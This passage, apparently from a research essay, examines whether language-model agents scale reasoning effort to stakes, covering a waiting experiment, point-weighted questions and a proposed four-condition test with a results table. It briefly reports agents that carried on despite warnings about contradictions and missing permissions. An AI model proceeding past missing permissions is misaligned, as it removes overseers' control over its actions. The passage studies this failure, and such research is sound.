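Further thought could hardly improve this choice, because two points are better than one and waiting carries no risk. It could only give the agent more chances to abandon the right answer. Many of the agents were also playing a character, such as a child who craves sweets, so eating early may have been in character. Without the characters, nearly all the agents waited, although those given compulsory questioning still did slightly worse. The experiment covers one small model and one simple choice. At a checkpoint, a specific question such as "Is there a seat on the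 later flight?" is probably safer than a general instruction to reflect, because the agent can look up the answer.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and carrying on

A model that puts the same effort into a 15-point question as a 2-point one may not have registered the point values, or it may have registered them without adjusting its effort. Better detection of high stakes would help only in the first case.

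The evidence somewhat favours the second explanation. The points were in the prompt, and several of the smaller models rearranged their work when the points changed, although their effort followed random points only weakly. Many of the agents that failed to stop had already received the information that should have stopped them, and some had repeated it. But text in a model's input may not affect what the model does, so receiving a warning doesn't prove that an agent registered it. The warnings were also more often about contradictions and missing permissions than about the size of the possible harm.

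Another possibility is that a model knows which question matters but can't control how long it reasons. Once it starts on a hard question, it may continue until it reaches an answer or runs out of tokens.

An experiment could separate these explanations by putting the same questions to fresh copies of a model under four conditions:

- The model ranks the questions by how serious a mistake would be, without solving them.
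- It solves them under a shared budget, with no advice.
- It solves them after seeing its own ranking.
- It solves them after the experimenter tells it which ones to spend most of its tokens on.

Using separate copies matters because asking a model about the stakes may itself make it pay attention to them.

| Ranks the questions correctly | Spends more on important ones without advice | Does so after seeing its ranking | Does so when told which ones | Likely explanation |
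|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | It doesn't recognise the stakes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | It can recognise them but doesn't consider them unprompted |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | It recognises them but doesn't treat them as a reason for effort |
| Yes | No | No | No | It can't control how long it reasons |

As in the experiments on people, only the stakes should vary. The same calculation might set the dose on a hospital pump in one version and be a practice exercise in another. Some versions could state the stakes in money, with small amounts in cents and large ones in dollars. A model that responds only to the size of the number would work harder for 500 cents than for 50 dollars.

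The questions should also include some that the model nearly always gets right with little reasoning and some that it gets wrong however long it reasons. If the model reasons longer about even these when the stakes are higher, it is responding to the stakes without accounting for whether more reasoning could help.
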